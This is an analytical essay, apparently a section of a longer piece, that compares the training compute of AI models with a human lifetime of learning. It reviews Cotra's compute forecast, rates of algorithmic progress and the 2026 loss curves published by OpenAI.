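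If the largest training run had kept growing 3.6-fold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have passed 1e27 FLOP early in 2026 and reached about 3e27 by December. But the best evidence from 2026 suggests that leading models need far less. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the statement, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 1e26 FLOP across all stages of training, and many used considerably less. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

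These models used at most a hundredth of the 1e28 FLOP that Forethought assumes for ASARA, so the gap to human learning could be closer to 2 orders of magnitude than 4.

### Cotra's market test

The growth of training runs allows a check on how Cotra's 2020 forecast treated low estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI. Companies had already trained models with about 1e23 FLOP and none had transformed the world, so she gave no probability to requirements below that level. She reduced, but did not eliminate, the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP.

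Her reasoning resembles the efficient-markets hypothesis in finance, which holds that obvious bargains don't last because somebody buys them. At the 2019 price of $10 million for 1e24 FLOP, a run of 1e23 FLOP cost about $1 million and a run of 1e27 cost about $10 billion. Thousands of companies could have paid $1 million for a model worth trillions, but very few could have paid $10 billion, so the absence of such a model is much weaker evidence against a requirement near 1e27 FLOP than against one near 1e23.

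The step removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. A bell curve centred on 1e27 FLOP with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, close to the distribution she used, has 21% of its probability below 1e23 and another 29% between 1e23 and 1e27. Removing 30% therefore means discarding everything below 1e23 and about a third of the probability between 1e23 and 1e27. Scaling the rest back up to 100% raises the median from 1e27 to about 1e29 FLOP. This shift of almost 2 OOMs, based on what companies had failed to build, is as large as the one a hundredfold error in the brain rate would cause.

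Algorithms have improved since 2020, so judging the step by later models requires converting their compute into 2020 terms. GPT-4 finished training in 2022 and used 2e25 FLOP. With software improving threefold a year, 2020 methods would have needed about nine times as much compute, or roughly 2e26 FLOP, to match it. GPT-4 became a very popular product, but it didn't change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, so the results so far support her scepticism about requirements up to roughly 1e26 FLOP.

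Models from 2026 can't test the range she discounted. Six years of threefold gains multiply to 3⁶ = 729, so a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is worth

1e26 × 729 ≈ 7e28 FLOP

in 2020 terms, well above 1e27. Even if one of the Claude models turned out to be transformative, it wouldn't show that she had been wrong to discount the lower figures.

The conclusion has held up better than the argument for it. In 2020, any large company could have afforded to build language models that turned out to be worth billions of dollars, but hardly anyone was building them. Companies can overlook a profitable investment for years when they don't believe it exists, so affordable training runs that nobody had attempted were weaker evidence than runs that companies had tried with disappointing results.

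### What 1e24 FLOP buys in 2026

A more direct comparison is to look at what a model trained with about the human amount of compute can do. If software has improved threefold a year since GPT-4 was trained, a 1e24 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to one with 3⁴ = 81 times as much compute, or about 8e25 FLOP, using GPT-4's software. It should produce a better model than the original GPT-4, which used about 2e25 FLOP.

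Small models bear this out. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, uses about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token and trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took

6 × 3.3e9 × 3.6e13 ≈ 7e23 FLOP,

slightly less than the human figure. It solved about 80% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for talented school students, which most adults couldn't come close to doing.

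The most efficient recipes of 2026 go further. Magic's $4 million model, which predicted text better than any open base model, probably used only a few times the human figure. If the company paid $2 an hour for chips that each sustained 4e14 FLOP/s, the money bought

2e6 hours × 3,600 × 4e14 ≈ 3e24 FLOP.

The smaller model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base used a tenth of that, or 3e23. Newer or cheaper chips would raise both totals, perhaps severalfold.

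Neither example shows that AI has caught up with human learning. The Qwen model's developers distilled it from larger models in the same family, and pretraining the largest of those took about 5e24 FLOP. Including that compute brings the total to about 5.5 human lifetimes of learning. The Qwen model was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, which equal 12,000 lifetimes of reading by Cotra's comparison (300 billion tokens to 100 lifetimes). Its own training compute stayed low only because the model is much smaller than a brain, with 3.3 billion active parameters against about 1e14 synapses. An AI can therefore match a person's learning compute while being thousands of times worse at learning from limited experience.

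The larger shortfall is in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. They included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model trained with 1e24 FLOP is very unlikely to meet a standard that the strongest available models can't.

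The size of the gap therefore depends on the skill. In competition mathematics, a model with less than a lifetime of compute outperforms most adults, so the formula gives a gap near or below zero. In the work of a research organisation, models that may have used 100 lifetimes' worth of compute still fall short, which would make the gap more than 2 orders of magnitude. Forethought's calculation avoids this variation by assuming an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Until such an AI exists, nobody can measure the gap that the calculation uses, and the compute of existing models gives only a rough idea of its size.

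### How fast software is closing the gap

Only better software can close the gap, because the formula uses the amount of compute an AI needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and bigger training runs don't reduce that amount.

Cotra was most wrong about the rate of software progress. She started from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the rate to 1.3-fold a year because researchers had been able to optimize directly for the image benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model, which might also require progress on several separate problems.

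Astral Codex Ten argues that the adjustment went in the wrong direction. The benchmark was an easy one on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and later work found that measured progress is ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Over six years, gains of 1.3-fold a year multiply to about 5 and gains of threefold a year to 729, so by 2026 the assumption was off by 2.2 orders of magnitude.

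In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures for compute and algorithms into Davidson's version and got 2030. The choice of biological anchor mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, using only the brain-based anchor for tasks lasting hours to days would barely have changed the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

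When a forecast uses the lifetime figure, a wide range for one input can hide the fact that another is treated as certain. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra's model gave wide distributions to the anchors but treated algorithmic progress as a single number. Cotra's results put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

The time it would take to close the standard gap of four orders of magnitude depends on how fast the compute needed falls, and estimates of that rate still differ. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 halvings, so if the compute needed halves every eight months, closing the gap would take 106 months, or about nine years.

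| Measured or assumed rate | Gain per year | Years to close 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 35 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Small language models, Patel and Han | 1.9 | 15 |
| Language models, halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 9 |
| Epoch's rate, used by Astral Codex Ten | 3.0 | 8 |

The rate for small models combines gains from better data and better models, which multiply to 44-fold in six years. All of these estimates are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a range of about 2 to 22 months for each halving, so closing the gap could take from 2 to 24 years. It also finds that increased compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement in language models over the period it covers.

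Some of the efficiency gains may be smaller in smaller training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The design might improve efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of 1e20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 1e25. Davidson thinks the effect on a software intelligence explosion is probably small, given how often AI companies seem to measure their progress. The effect could matter more for the comparison with people. To reach human efficiency from 1e28 FLOP, developers have to get the same ability from a run 10,000 times smaller, and an improvement that helps only at large scale wouldn't be enough.

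### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures

These rates mostly describe progress before 2026. The most striking evidence of a change since then comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published how well the company's base models predict text and proposed that AI developers use this measure to set shared safety standards. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training.

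The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in the test text, and average the results.

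Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it (e^0.022 is 1.02 and e^0.156 is 1.17). Loss fell more in nine months at the new pace than it would have in five years at the old one.

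If efficiency progress sped up by the same factor of 7.1, a threefold annual gain would become a gain of about 2,400-fold (3^7.1), which would close 4 OOMs in 14 months. METR has since said that the acceleration could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The same calculation gives 25 months for a fourfold acceleration and 10 months for a tenfold one.

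These times are almost certainly too short, because larger training runs also lower loss. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would have liked a plot of loss against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better software.

The old rate may also have been unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes this to two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. On that account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used chips it already had for a series of larger runs. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by about 0.046 a year, roughly twice the old rate. Under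 the same crude conversion, the 4-OOM gap would last about four years.

Anthropic's figures fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less distinct, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

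Part of the break could come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the later models look worse than they were and flatten the early part of the curve. Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

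Even an accurate loss curve would leave out much of what makes AI useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

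In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how common such gains are among reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction, although he isn't sure this holds for closed models.

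The mismatch occurs in the other direction too. The loss of OpenAI's base models began falling much faster in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a break at that point. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from METR researchers, which is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning before an answer. That skill raises a model's score on both indexes but isn't reflected in its base-model loss.

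Loss is an especially poor guide to the distance between AI and people, because no one knows what loss corresponds to a competent adult. Programmers don't learn by guessing the next fragment of OpenAI's code, and a programmer who guessed badly might still be better at deciding what to build than a model that guessed well. The compute needed to reach a given loss could therefore fall at a quite different rate from the compute needed to do a programmer's job.
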